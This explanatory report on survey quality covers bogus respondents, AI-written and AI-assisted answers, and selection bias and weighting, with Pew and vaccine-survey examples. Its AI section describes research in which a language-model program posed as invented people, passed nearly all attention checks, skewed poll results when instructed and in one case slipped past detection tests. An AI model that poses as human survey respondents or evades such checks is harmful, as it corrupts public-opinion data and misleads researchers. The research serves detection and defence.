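The Pew Research Center's 2020 study is still the broadest count of bogus respondents. Pew classed a respondent as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything they were asked about. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 6% of the samples from three opt-in suppliers, 7% on a website where workers do small paid tasks, and 1% on two panels recruited through random home addresses.

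The last of the four criteria depended on seven questions about the 2010 health care law, known as Obamacare, and political figures including Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron. Hardly anyone sincerely likes them all, but most bogus respondents said they did. Of everyone Pew flagged, 78% approved of Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare. Flagging people for always approving raises these figures, but when Pew set those people aside, 80% of the people who had taken the survey more than once still approved of Obamacare, compared with about half of the public. When Pew shuffled the order of the answers in a follow-up experiment, the respondents still chose the positive ones, so they were reading at least enough to find them. Pew guesses that they thought they were taking a market research survey and wanted to please the sponsor.

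When Pew asked people on the paid-task website what elected leaders in Washington should get done, dozens pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington, apparently because those came up when they put the question into a search engine.

### What false answers do to a percentage

The previous section's formula assumed that bogus respondents always say yes. The 2020 figures suggest something closer to 80%. Keep b for the bogus share and p for the true share, and let y be the share of bogus respondents who say yes. The honest part of the sample contributes (1 − b) × p, the bogus part contributes b × y, and so:

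observed share = (1 − b) × p + b × y

error = b × (y − p)

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 100 respondents are bogus, and 80 of those say yes when asked whether they hold a certain opinion. If 3% of the public hold it, 27 of the 900 honest respondents also say yes, so the pollster counts 107 and reports 10.7%. If half the public hold it, 450 honest respondents say yes, and the pollster reports 53%.

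The table gives the reported figure for several true shares, with y at 80% throughout.

| True share | 5% bogus | 10% bogus | 20% bogus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 32% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 53% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When the true share is 80%, the bogus respondents don't distort the estimate, because they give that answer as often as the public does. When the true share is higher, they lower the estimate slightly.

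About 22% of the under-30s would have to be bogus to turn Pew's 3% into The Economist's 20% if y is 80%. That share is high but possible, because bogus respondents often claim to be young. The abortion result is harder to explain by bogus respondents alone. About a third of the young respondents would have to be bogus to turn 23% into 48%, even if all the bogus ones chose an answer opposing abortion. Some of that gap probably had other causes, such as chance in a small subgroup or unusually conservative young people on the panel.

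If monthly churchgoing really stayed at 8% and the 2018 data were clean, a bogus share of 5.6% in 2024 would be enough to produce the 12% reported. If only half of the bogus respondents claimed to attend monthly, the share would have to be 9.5%. Both shares are ordinary for an unprotected opt-in sample. In any trend, a constant bogus share slightly shrinks the measured change, but if fraud grows between surveys, rare behaviours will seem to be spreading when nothing has changed.

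### What this means for questions about AI

Bogus respondents usually have little effect on estimates of common worries about AI, but they can greatly inflate estimates of rare views and behaviours, especially when a poll breaks them down by age. Suppose a poll asks whether a chatbot is the respondent's closest friend, and 5% of every age group would truthfully say yes. Suppose also that 15% of respondents who say they are under 30 are bogus, as are 2% of those over 65, and that bogus respondents say yes 80% of the time. Those are roughly the shares who said yes to nearly everything in Pew's 2021 opt-in samples. The poll would then show 16% of young adults and 6.5% of older ones with a chatbot as their closest friend, and a newspaper could report an age gap that doesn't exist. If 60% of every age group worried that AI would cost people jobs, the same false answers would raise the figure for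 young adults only to 63% and leave older ones at about 60%.

Bogus respondents can also create false correlations between answers. Suppose 10% of adults pay for a chatbot, 10% believe AI secretly runs the government, and the two are unrelated. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are bogus and say yes to both, 109 of the 190 who report paying for a chatbot (57%) will also report the belief, compared with 10% of everyone else. An analyst who didn't suspect the data would conclude that paying for chatbots goes with conspiracy thinking.

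When a question offers a list of answers instead of a "yes", inattentive people tend to pick an answer near the top, so careful pollsters vary the order between respondents. This stops any one answer from benefiting from its position, but it doesn't remove the false answers. If two options appear in random order, bogus respondents who always pick the top one will split evenly between them. In the formula, y becomes 50%, so if 10% of respondents are bogus, a true 3% is measured as 7.7%.

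### Pew's test of three ways to remove them

If pollsters could reliably identify and remove bogus respondents, little of this would matter. Mercer tested how well they can. Pew surveyed 11,114 US adults from November 14 to 19, 2024, just after the presidential election. It recruited them from a large online marketplace, Cint's Lucid, through CloudResearch, a company that also sells a screening service. Pew set no quotas and did not end anyone's survey for failing a check. It could therefore apply each method to the same people afterwards, remove those the method would have rejected, weight the rest to census figures and compare the results.

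One method used trap questions, a kind of attention check in which a yes answer is almost certainly false. Besides the question about the International Space Station, Pew asked about Fizzypress, a social media site it had invented (6% said they used it), payments from a federal railroad agency that closed in 1920 (9%), and service on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built (8%). In all, 18% of respondents said yes to at least one.

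Another method was Sentry, a CloudResearch system that gives people a few questions before the survey and inspects their device, location and browser. Almost half of the 11,114 respondents (5,369) failed at least one of its checks. The third method, common among political campaigns, was to look respondents up in a national voter file. Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses, and only 49% agreed to give them. Pew found a match for 73% of those, which left 36% of the original sample.

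Pew didn't know which respondents were really bogus, so it judged each method by the quality of the answers that remained. It counted people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions and measured how much the results changed when it swapped the order of the answer options. It also asked people to write one thing that politicians in Washington should know about their situation, then sorted the replies.

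Sorting the answers took some care, because a short or misspelled answer can be sincere. Mercer had two people independently code 300 answers, and they agreed closely (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). People then coded another 900. The team adjusted its instructions to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, until it agreed with the human coding on 89% of the 1,200, then had it code the rest. Of all the answers, 69% were relevant. Another 19% of people declined to answer or had nothing to say, which Pew counted as acceptable. The other 12% were problematic. Most of these were non sequiturs, like "Pizza" or an advertisement for a bank account. Others praised a product or were strings of random letters. About 1% seemed to be written by a chatbot, though the coders could recognise only the obvious cases.

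The table compares the full sample with what was left after each method.

| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Same, ages 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Same, Hispanic adults | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
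| Same, ages 18–29 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points (true figure: −2) | 0 | +3 | +6 | +7 |

Trap questions did well, although the first line overstates their success. Someone who says yes to everything will fail a yes/no trap question, so removing those who failed was bound to reduce the number of yes-sayers. The written answers and the order effects are fairer tests, and on these the trap questions removed roughly half of the problem.

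Voter file matching made most results worse. People who refused to give a name and address were better respondents than those who agreed. Of those who refused, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Honest people were protecting their privacy, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else. A match to the voter file is therefore little evidence that a respondent's answers are honest, though it may still be useful for other purposes, such as checking whether people voted.

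### What screening misses

The most familiar attention check is an instruction to pick a particular answer. In its 2020 study, Pew told respondents to choose "Silver", and 84% of the bogus respondents did. 87% of them also passed a check for finishing too quickly. After both checks, 3% to 7% of the interviews from opt-in sources were still bogus. People who take surveys for a living learn to spot such instructions, and following one doesn't show that their other answers are true.

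Checks that use impossible claims are harder to pass by luck. Someone who answers yes or no at random has a 1 in 16 chance of avoiding all four of Pew's traps. But people who have learned to answer no to odd questions will pass every time, as will careful readers who lie only about their age. Using chatbots to write answers to open-ended questions makes it even easier for false respondents to avoid detection.

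Strict screening can also remove honest respondents. About a third of the whole sample failed Sentry's check on written answers, but only 12% gave a problematic written answer in the survey itself, so Sentry probably rejected many honest people who had typed something short or careless. If such people think differently about AI from those who write full sentences on request, removing them introduces a new selection bias. YouGov says that fewer than 1% of its British panel members now fail its fraud tests, but that figure counts only the people the tests catch. The 2024 churchgoing data also passed YouGov's checks until the company tried new ones.

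In the last line of the table, the unscreened sample had Trump and Kamala Harris level at 48% each, close to Trump's actual win of 50% to 48%. Every method of removing bogus respondents made the estimate worse. The honest respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had offset this by claiming in large numbers to have voted for Trump. Mercer doubts that the bogus respondents were Republicans. In Pew's 2021 samples, people who said yes to everything claimed by wide margins to have voted for Joe Biden, so they may just name whoever won.

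Two errors had cancelled out, and Pew knew this only because it could compare its results with the official vote count. Attitudes toward AI have no official count, so if screening moves a figure by five points, the pollster can't tell whether the figure is now more or less accurate.

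## AI programs and AI-assisted answers in online surveys

The false respondents in the last section were mostly people, who can each complete only a limited number of surveys a day. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that a program can complete surveys instead. He built it around o4-mini, an OpenAI language model. For each survey he gave the program an invented identity, with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state drawn at random to resemble the US population. The model then answered each question based on that identity and its earlier answers. An invented 88-year-old, for example, reported having three children and spending no time at children's sports events.

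Westwood gave 300 of these identities 20 attention checks from published studies. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed to have visited the moon or gone two weeks without sleep, so trap questions like Mercer's would probably not have detected it, though they work fairly well against people who say yes to everything.

In these trials, Westwood tested mainly the program's answers, which he generated directly from the model to save time. He showed separately that the full program could fill in a survey on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform. He did not compare its answers with those of a large human sample or test whether it could join a panel, keep an account there and receive invitations. His results do establish that a coherent set of answers is no longer evidence that a person gave them.

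Westwood estimates that using an AI program to complete a typical survey costs about five cents, while the survey might pay $1.50. In the Pew Research Center interview on bogus respondents, Kennedy imagines someone with five accounts who takes 200 surveys a day on each, at $1 apiece, and collects $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, the same person would earn about $22. Westwood likewise expects samples recruited from random addresses or telephone numbers to be largely immune. He considers open-enrolment "river" samples, which recruit passing visitors from websites, the most exposed.

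### How many fake answers it takes

Westwood also calculated how many fake answers from AI programs favouring one candidate would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

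When a poll is close, a few fake answers can reverse its result. Suppose programs make up a share b of the sample and all back the side that trails by d among the genuine respondents. The lead disappears when b = d/(1 + d). In Navigator's October survey, 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, so d was about one point. Ten fake answers in a sample of 1,000 would have produced a tie, and a few more would have reversed the order. Lowering the share who wanted more regulation from 66% to 50% would have taken about 240 fake answers in 1,000.

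Having several polls on the same question gives limited protection against fake answers. In a simulated series of ten polls, Westwood added fewer than 30 fake answers to each of five polls of 1,500 people. That was enough to make a narrow lead in the average look like a tie, and none of the five polls looked like an outlier. Outside election campaigns, there may be only one or two recent polls on a question, so a single bad one can shape the news coverage.

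### Estimates of AI agent respondents

Studies of how widely AI is used to answer online surveys have counted two different things. An AI agent respondent is a program that completes a whole survey with no person answering. An AI-assisted answer is one that a human respondent took wholly or partly from a chatbot. One operator can run hundreds of agents, while a person who consults a chatbot still counts as one respondent and may answer most of the questions unaided.

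Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, mainly with an automated check of the environment in which each respondent took the survey. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small paid tasks, and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged cases were probably older scripted bots rather than modern language models, because their responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots the researchers ran through the survey for comparison beat humans on nearly every measure.

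Prolific, a company whose opt-in panel many academics use, built the check and paid for the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. In a trial, the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI programs and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, reasonably objected that outsiders can't verify its findings because Prolific has not given them access to the check. A trial on five known programs also can't show how the check would perform against one built to evade it.

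In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave 12 AI detection tests to 211 people who took the survey in person and to a range of AI agents. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the humans failed them. Five separated the two groups well, including a check on how respondents typed and hidden instructions that only software would read. The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of these five as possible AI. By that standard, five of the verified humans (2.4%) failed, as did every agent that ran without human help except one whose designer had seen the tests in advance. The researchers all work at universities and published their materials and data.

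| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified humans, in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

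It is tempting to read the last column as the share of AI agents. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal, do so when they describe "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms". But humans fail the tests too. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag a share f of humans, the true share of agents is:

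agents = (share failing − f) / (1 − f)

Setting f at 2.4% lowers Prolific's 6.0% to 3.7% and the Qualtrics panel's 19.6% to 17.6%. These figures still assume that people at home fail the tests as rarely as people taking the survey in person, which is probably wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that online respondents may look up answers or paste in text, which can make them fail the tests even when no agent is involved. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) makes a similar objection to treating unusual response times as a sign of bots.

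The typing test gives a tighter limit on the share of agents. All the unaided agents failed it, again apart from the one whose designer knew the tests. If the agents on real panels are like them, their share can't be higher than the share of respondents who failed the test. On Prolific that was 1.5%, or three people, which is close to what Gordon and colleagues found. The other suppliers' results still differ from Gordon's. This may be partly because some people pasted in chatbot answers, and partly because Gordon's study used respondents with high approval ratings. Chance also matters, since the Qualtrics panel had only 102 respondents, and its 11.8% would have a margin of error of about 6 points even if the sample had been random.

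### Estimates of AI-assisted answers

Estimates of AI assistance on Prolific alone range from 1% to 45%, mostly because researchers have measured different things. The 45% comes from *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) and is the share of participants in a pilot study who tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open-ended question. Some had plainly used a chatbot, since their answers included lines such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Others may have copied the question for another reason, so the figure is at best an upper limit.

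Asking people directly gave a lower number. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions at least once.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded what respondents typed, copied and pasted while answering a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI assistance in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They had only about 50 respondents for each version of the survey, and no way to confirm their suspicions. When they asked Prolific respondents not to use AI, they found no suspected cases. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, data quality got worse.

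The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which examined people's conversations with ChatGPT. In an earlier, unrelated study, 767 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific had donated their chat histories. The researchers asked them for their Prolific records too, and obtained a sample of 408 people who had together completed 712,930 tasks between December 2022 and February 2026. They then matched chat times to task times and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

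AI had contributed in 7,100 cases, or 1.0%, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Yet 68% of the 408 participants had used it at least once. They had completed about 1,750 tasks each, so someone who asked ChatGPT for help once in three years counts towards the 68% but barely affects the 1%. Pollsters need to know the share of responses that involved AI.

The 21 heaviest users of AI, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%. A platform could in principle find such users by comparing people's records across surveys, but nothing suggests that they were being penalized. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from surveys whose instructions clearly banned AI.

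Self-selection is a concern because people who cheat with ChatGPT might not want to hand over the evidence. Only 425 of the 767 agreed to share their Prolific records. Sehgal and colleagues found that those who declined used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed, but this doesn't show that they used it for surveys equally often. The study also missed other chatbots, which 76.5% of the donors used more than once a month. On the other hand, everyone in the group used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of Prolific members in a separate survey, which would push the estimate up. The true figure could well be 2% or 3%, but a figure like 30% across ordinary surveys would be hard to reconcile with these records.

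People also use AI to answer multiple-choice opinion questions. About 55% of the assisted submissions involved using ChatGPT for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or preference, and about half involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers.

Most of this research concerns Prolific, one of the better panels. There is much less evidence on marketplaces and general commercial panels, where many opinion polls buy respondents. Gordon and colleagues found that the quality of data from human respondents was worst on marketplaces, and that difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance.

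### Westwood and his critics

Westwood and Samuel Frederick (2026) followed up with a letter arguing that AI contamination is "real and substantial", after auditing one platform for signs such as fast typing and pasted text. According to Sehgal and colleagues, they projected that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. This would require the assisted responses to differ from the rest by about 52 points (2.3 divided by 0.044), which is possible on some questions but far from typical. Sehgal and colleagues also cite an opposite case. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) estimated that 10% assistance would shrink an experiment's effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as one would expect if the assisted answers showed no effect.

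Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected to both of Westwood's papers. They distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain a panel account by themselves from one survey to the next. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that the third is much harder because good panels verify devices and track members' behaviour over time. They also think the audit's rate is too high, since nothing indicates that Westwood and Frederick first took the usual steps to discourage AI use. PNAS, which had published Westwood's papers, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the critics posted it themselves.

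Their first objection is strong, and it limits what Westwood's 99.8% shows about real polls. Their complaint that he withheld his code is only partly fair, because he published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into live surveys, to prevent misuse. The same complaint applies more strongly to Prolific's detection check. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against determined attackers.

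Some of the critics have declared commercial ties. Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, and David Rothschild, of Microsoft Research, used to advise it. Both worked on the ten-platform study. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has cited that study in an open letter that called the threat more hypothetical than empirical for now. Soubhik Barari works at NORC, whose random-sample panel would, if anything, gain from alarm about opt-in surveys.

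The two sides disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Westwood writes that he is not claiming AI programs dominate online panels, and he doubts anyone can measure exactly how many there are. Gordon told Retraction Watch that things were changing so fast that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### Which way the errors would push polls about AI

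AI companies and campaigners for regulation both have reasons to want a particular poll result. There seems to be no documented case of anyone flooding a poll about AI with programs, but Westwood's experiments suggest that the programs would follow instructions to skew the results. Adding one sentence telling the program to favour the Republicans raised support for the party's 2028 presidential candidate from 38% to 97%. The mix of parties reported by the simulated respondents stayed much the same, so a pollster who weighted by party would not have noticed.

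Cost would not stop someone trying to influence opinion. Only one agent passed all of the tests Zhang and colleagues tried it on, and it cost $6.23 per survey to run, against a payment of $1. They reasonably conclude that nobody could make a living from it. But a person trying to influence opinion doesn't need to make a profit, and 50 completed surveys would cost a little over $300. Getting into the right survey is harder. Prolific has about 102,000 active members in the United States, so someone would need around 1,000 accounts to expect ten fake respondents in a random sample of 1,000 members.

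Programs and chatbots could also bias a poll without anyone intending it. The only direct evidence on a question about AI comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On MTurk, removing the flagged respondents lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from verified humans' average. These results could mean that language models make the public look more relaxed about AI, but they could also reflect the views of people who let a chatbot fill in their surveys, who presumably find the practice acceptable.

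On other topics, the models' answers have leaned in particular directions. When Westwood gave his program no partisan instructions, it favoured the Democratic candidate by 56% to 38%, even though the invented people included only slightly more Democrats than Republicans. Asked to name America's main military rival, it chose China 86% of the time. Xu and Malkin cite research in which chatbot answers were more positive and less varied than people's. An AI-assisted sample might therefore underrepresent both people who expect catastrophe and people who dismiss the danger. Nobody seems to have published a test of which way the models lean on AI risk, so the direction of the error is unknown.

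An upper limit on the size of the error is easier to estimate. If AI-assisted answers make up 1% of a sample, they can't move any percentage by more than a point, which is less than most of the errors in Pew's comparison with official statistics. If they make up 12% and differ from the honest answers by 30 points, the error is 3.6 points. An error that large would matter, and a pollster using a poor panel can't rule it out.

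### Polls without respondents, and AAPOR's advice

Some companies have replaced respondents with a language model, which they ask what the public would say. This practice is called silicon sampling. Pew Research Center, which has tried it only as an experiment, reports that such estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement. Understating disagreement would be a serious fault in polls about AI, which are often meant to measure it. Kennedy also argues that the point of a poll is to ask people, so even an accurate imitation would not serve that purpose.

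AAPOR, the pollsters' professional body, commissioned a task force on these questions, and it reported in May 2026. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, warn that synthetic responses carry particularly serious risks when pollsters use them for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploration. They want every pollster who uses AI to disclose which tasks it did, how many human respondents took part, and how people checked and supervised the work. They also advise pollsters not to assume that a model that did well on one task will do well on another, or will still do well after an update, and not to rely only on language models to check other language models. Four of the 13 authors, including Rothschild, had signed the reply to Westwood.

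Disclosing the number of human respondents would let a reader tell a simulated poll from a real one. It wouldn't reveal programs that the pollster had failed to catch, because the pollster would have counted them as people. To help detect those, Westwood recommends asking the panel company how often it re-verifies members' identities, how many surveys they may take in a day, how many quality checks they have failed, and whether they log on from where they claim to live. He would treat a company that can't or won't answer as high-risk.

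However, stricter identity checks would also keep out some real people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest video monitoring, eye tracking and other biometric checks, but they expect undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry to be among the most likely to refuse. These people may well have distinctive views about AI and surveillance.

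## Vaccine surveys and the limits of weighting

Selection bias can make a survey badly wrong even if every respondent is a real person telling the truth. This is unusually easy to see in surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States, because in 2021 health authorities were counting doses while pollsters were asking people whether they had received one.

### Three surveys and an official count

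Delphi-Facebook was the largest of these surveys. Each day Facebook invited a random sample of its users to take a Carnegie Mellon University questionnaire, and about 250,000 people a week completed it. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey invited people at randomly chosen addresses by email and text message and collected about 75,000 responses in each round. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 members of a probability-based panel at a time for the news site Axios.

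Valerie Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared all three surveys with official figures for the share of adults who had received at least one dose. By May 2021, Delphi-Facebook was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse 14 points too high, while the Axios-Ipsos poll was off by 4.2 points. The usual formula gives a sample of 250,000 a margin of error of 0.2 points, so a reader who relied on it would have been almost certain of an estimate that was badly wrong.

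Bradley and colleagues also calculated effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would typically be just as far off as the survey. A simple random sample of n people misses a share near 50% by about 0.5/√n, so Delphi-Facebook's error of 0.17 corresponds to an n of about 9. The same formula gives about 13 for Household Pulse and about 140 for the Axios-Ipsos poll. Bradley and colleagues likewise put Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size below 10 in April 2021.

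None of the three surveys was a typical opt-in panel. Nobody could sign up for them, so professional survey-takers had no easy way in, and false answers given for money can't explain much of the error. The remaining error is mainly due to selection, because vaccinated people were more likely to accept the invitation. Weighting didn't remove this bias. The Census Bureau weighted its survey on education and race, which Delphi-Facebook did not, and its estimate of vaccine uptake was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues tested other weights and found that they explained little of the gap between the surveys.

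In India, a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overstated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, while a smaller survey of about 2,700 people overstated it by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with official records and found a median error of 9.8 points. Every random-sample survey conducted purely by telephone or purely online overstated vaccination in that age group. Some nonprobability web surveys were quite accurate, but as a group they varied the most.

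### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who worked on the American vaccine study, had already shown how a huge sample can contain so little information. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that the error of any unweighted sample average is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the population size and n is the sample size. σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population. For a yes/no opinion held by a share p of the population, σ is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.5 when half the public holds it. ρ is the correlation, across everyone in the population, between being in the sample (1 if they are, 0 if not) and holding the opinion (1 if they do, 0 if not).

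Let R be the first column, G the second, and f = n/N. The population average of R is f, so the sample's average opinion is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance is the correlation of R and G multiplied by their standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which equals √((N − n)/n). The proof does not depend on how the pollster found the sample.

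For a poll of 1,000 people from an adult population of 260 million, the middle term is about 510. If half the public holds an opinion and ρ is only 0.0002, the error is 0.0002 × 510 × 0.5 = 0.051, or about 5 points. That is roughly the average error of Pew's opt-in samples in 2021.

A correlation of 0.0002 looks negligible only because any one sample includes a tiny share of the population. In this poll, 551 respondents would hold the opinion and 449 would not, so people who hold it were 23% more likely to end up in the sample. A panel could plausibly appeal 23% more to people who like new technology. Under random sampling, ρ still varies by chance, but its typical size is 1/√N, or 0.00006 here.

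A bigger sample still doesn't reduce the error. If people who hold the opinion stay 23% more likely to take part, a survey of 100,000 has a middle term ten times smaller but a ρ ten times larger, so its estimate is also 55%. Only the margin of error shrinks, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

Meng estimated from a large 2016 election survey that ρ for Donald Trump's voters was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the estimate for 2024 with 60,000 adults from YouGov's panel, matched to the population on traits such as sex and race. Among confirmed voters, ρ for Trump was −0.003. The unweighted state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22. The state figures include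 people who didn't vote, which exaggerates the error a little, but the error was almost as large among confirmed voters.

Chooi then used ρ from the 2016 survey to correct the 2024 state figures, which cut the typical error on Trump's share from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years. Pollsters who ask about AI can't use this method, because they have no earlier official result from which to calculate ρ.

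### What the vaccine case leaves open

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, reply to an early version of Bradley's paper. They accept that their survey overstated vaccination, but object to using one number to judge a survey designed to detect changes over time and differences between places. By early May 2021, the survey's ranking of the states agreed well with the official one, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. They calculate that a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately that summer.

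This defence holds only if the bias is about the same in every group the analyst compares. That can be far from true of opt-in panels, whose errors in Pew's comparison were much larger for young and Hispanic adults than for older people.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that a fixed response bias can produce a growing error. In their example, half the population is twice as likely as the other half to get vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the keener half has had a dose, the true national figure is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% of the keener half has had one, the true figure is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though nobody's willingness to respond has changed. A panel with too many early adopters would exaggerate the growth of chatbot use in the same way.

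Reinhart and Tibshirani's last objection is that the surveys asked different questions. Delphi-Facebook and Household Pulse asked people directly whether they had had a vaccination. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Unvaccinated people who were embarrassed to say so could mention a relative instead. Nobody had asked the same population both versions, so Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility. But Bradley and colleagues record a 14-point wording effect in YouGov's polling, so wording could account for part of the gap. If it does, the ρ calculated from the total error measures more than selection. Meng had already cautioned in 2018 that the identity holds only if the recorded answers can be trusted, which they can't be in opt-in panels with many bogus respondents.

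### Raking, step by step

A pollster can't change how much the public's opinions vary, and the sample size is fixed once the interviews are done. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) therefore describes data quality, the ρ term, as the only one of the three terms that an analyst controls. Weighting is the usual way to improve it. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains that, for an opt-in sample, pollsters try to estimate weights that imitate those of a random sample.

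The most common weighting method is raking, which adjusts the sample to match one population total at a time and repeats until they all match. Suppose an opt-in sample of 1,000 contains 240 men with a degree, 160 men without one, 260 women with a degree and 340 women without one. The sample is therefore 40% men and 50% graduates. Suppose the population is 48% men and 29% graduates. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.

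| Stage | Men | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| After adjusting for sex | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| After adjusting for education | 44.3% | 29.0% |
| After adjusting for sex again | 48.0% | 29.5% |
| After adjusting for education again | 47.9% | 29.0% |

The pollster first multiplies every man's weight by 48/40 and every woman's by 52/60. This corrects the shares of men and women but slightly raises the share of graduates, because a larger proportion of the men have degrees. The pollster then multiplies graduates' weights by 29/51.3 and everyone else's by 71/48.7, which moves the shares of men and women off target again. Each adjustment introduces a smaller error than the one before, and after four, the shares of men and graduates are both within 0.1 points of their targets.

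By then each man without a degree counts as about 1.9 people and each woman with a degree as about 0.45. Unequal weights make a sample less precise. The standard correction, set out in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 1,000 respondents are about as informative as 800 with equal weights.

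Raking needs only the population total for each trait. A pollster who knows the share of men and the share of graduates doesn't need to know how many men are graduates.

### An invented panel with too many chatbot users

Suppose that half of the public uses chatbots, and that 40% of users and 60% of non-users worry about AI. The true share of worried people is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%.

Suppose an opt-in panel recruits online, and chatbot users make up 70% of its members in every age and education group but only half of the public. If 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried about AI risk, regardless of age or education, the panel's poll reports 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%, while the true figure is 50%. Weighting by age and education doesn't change the result, because every age and education group in the sample shows 46%. The weighted poll matches the census on age and education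 but is still 4 points too low. For a sample of 1,000, an error this large requires a correlation (ρ) of only about −0.00016 between being in the sample and being worried.

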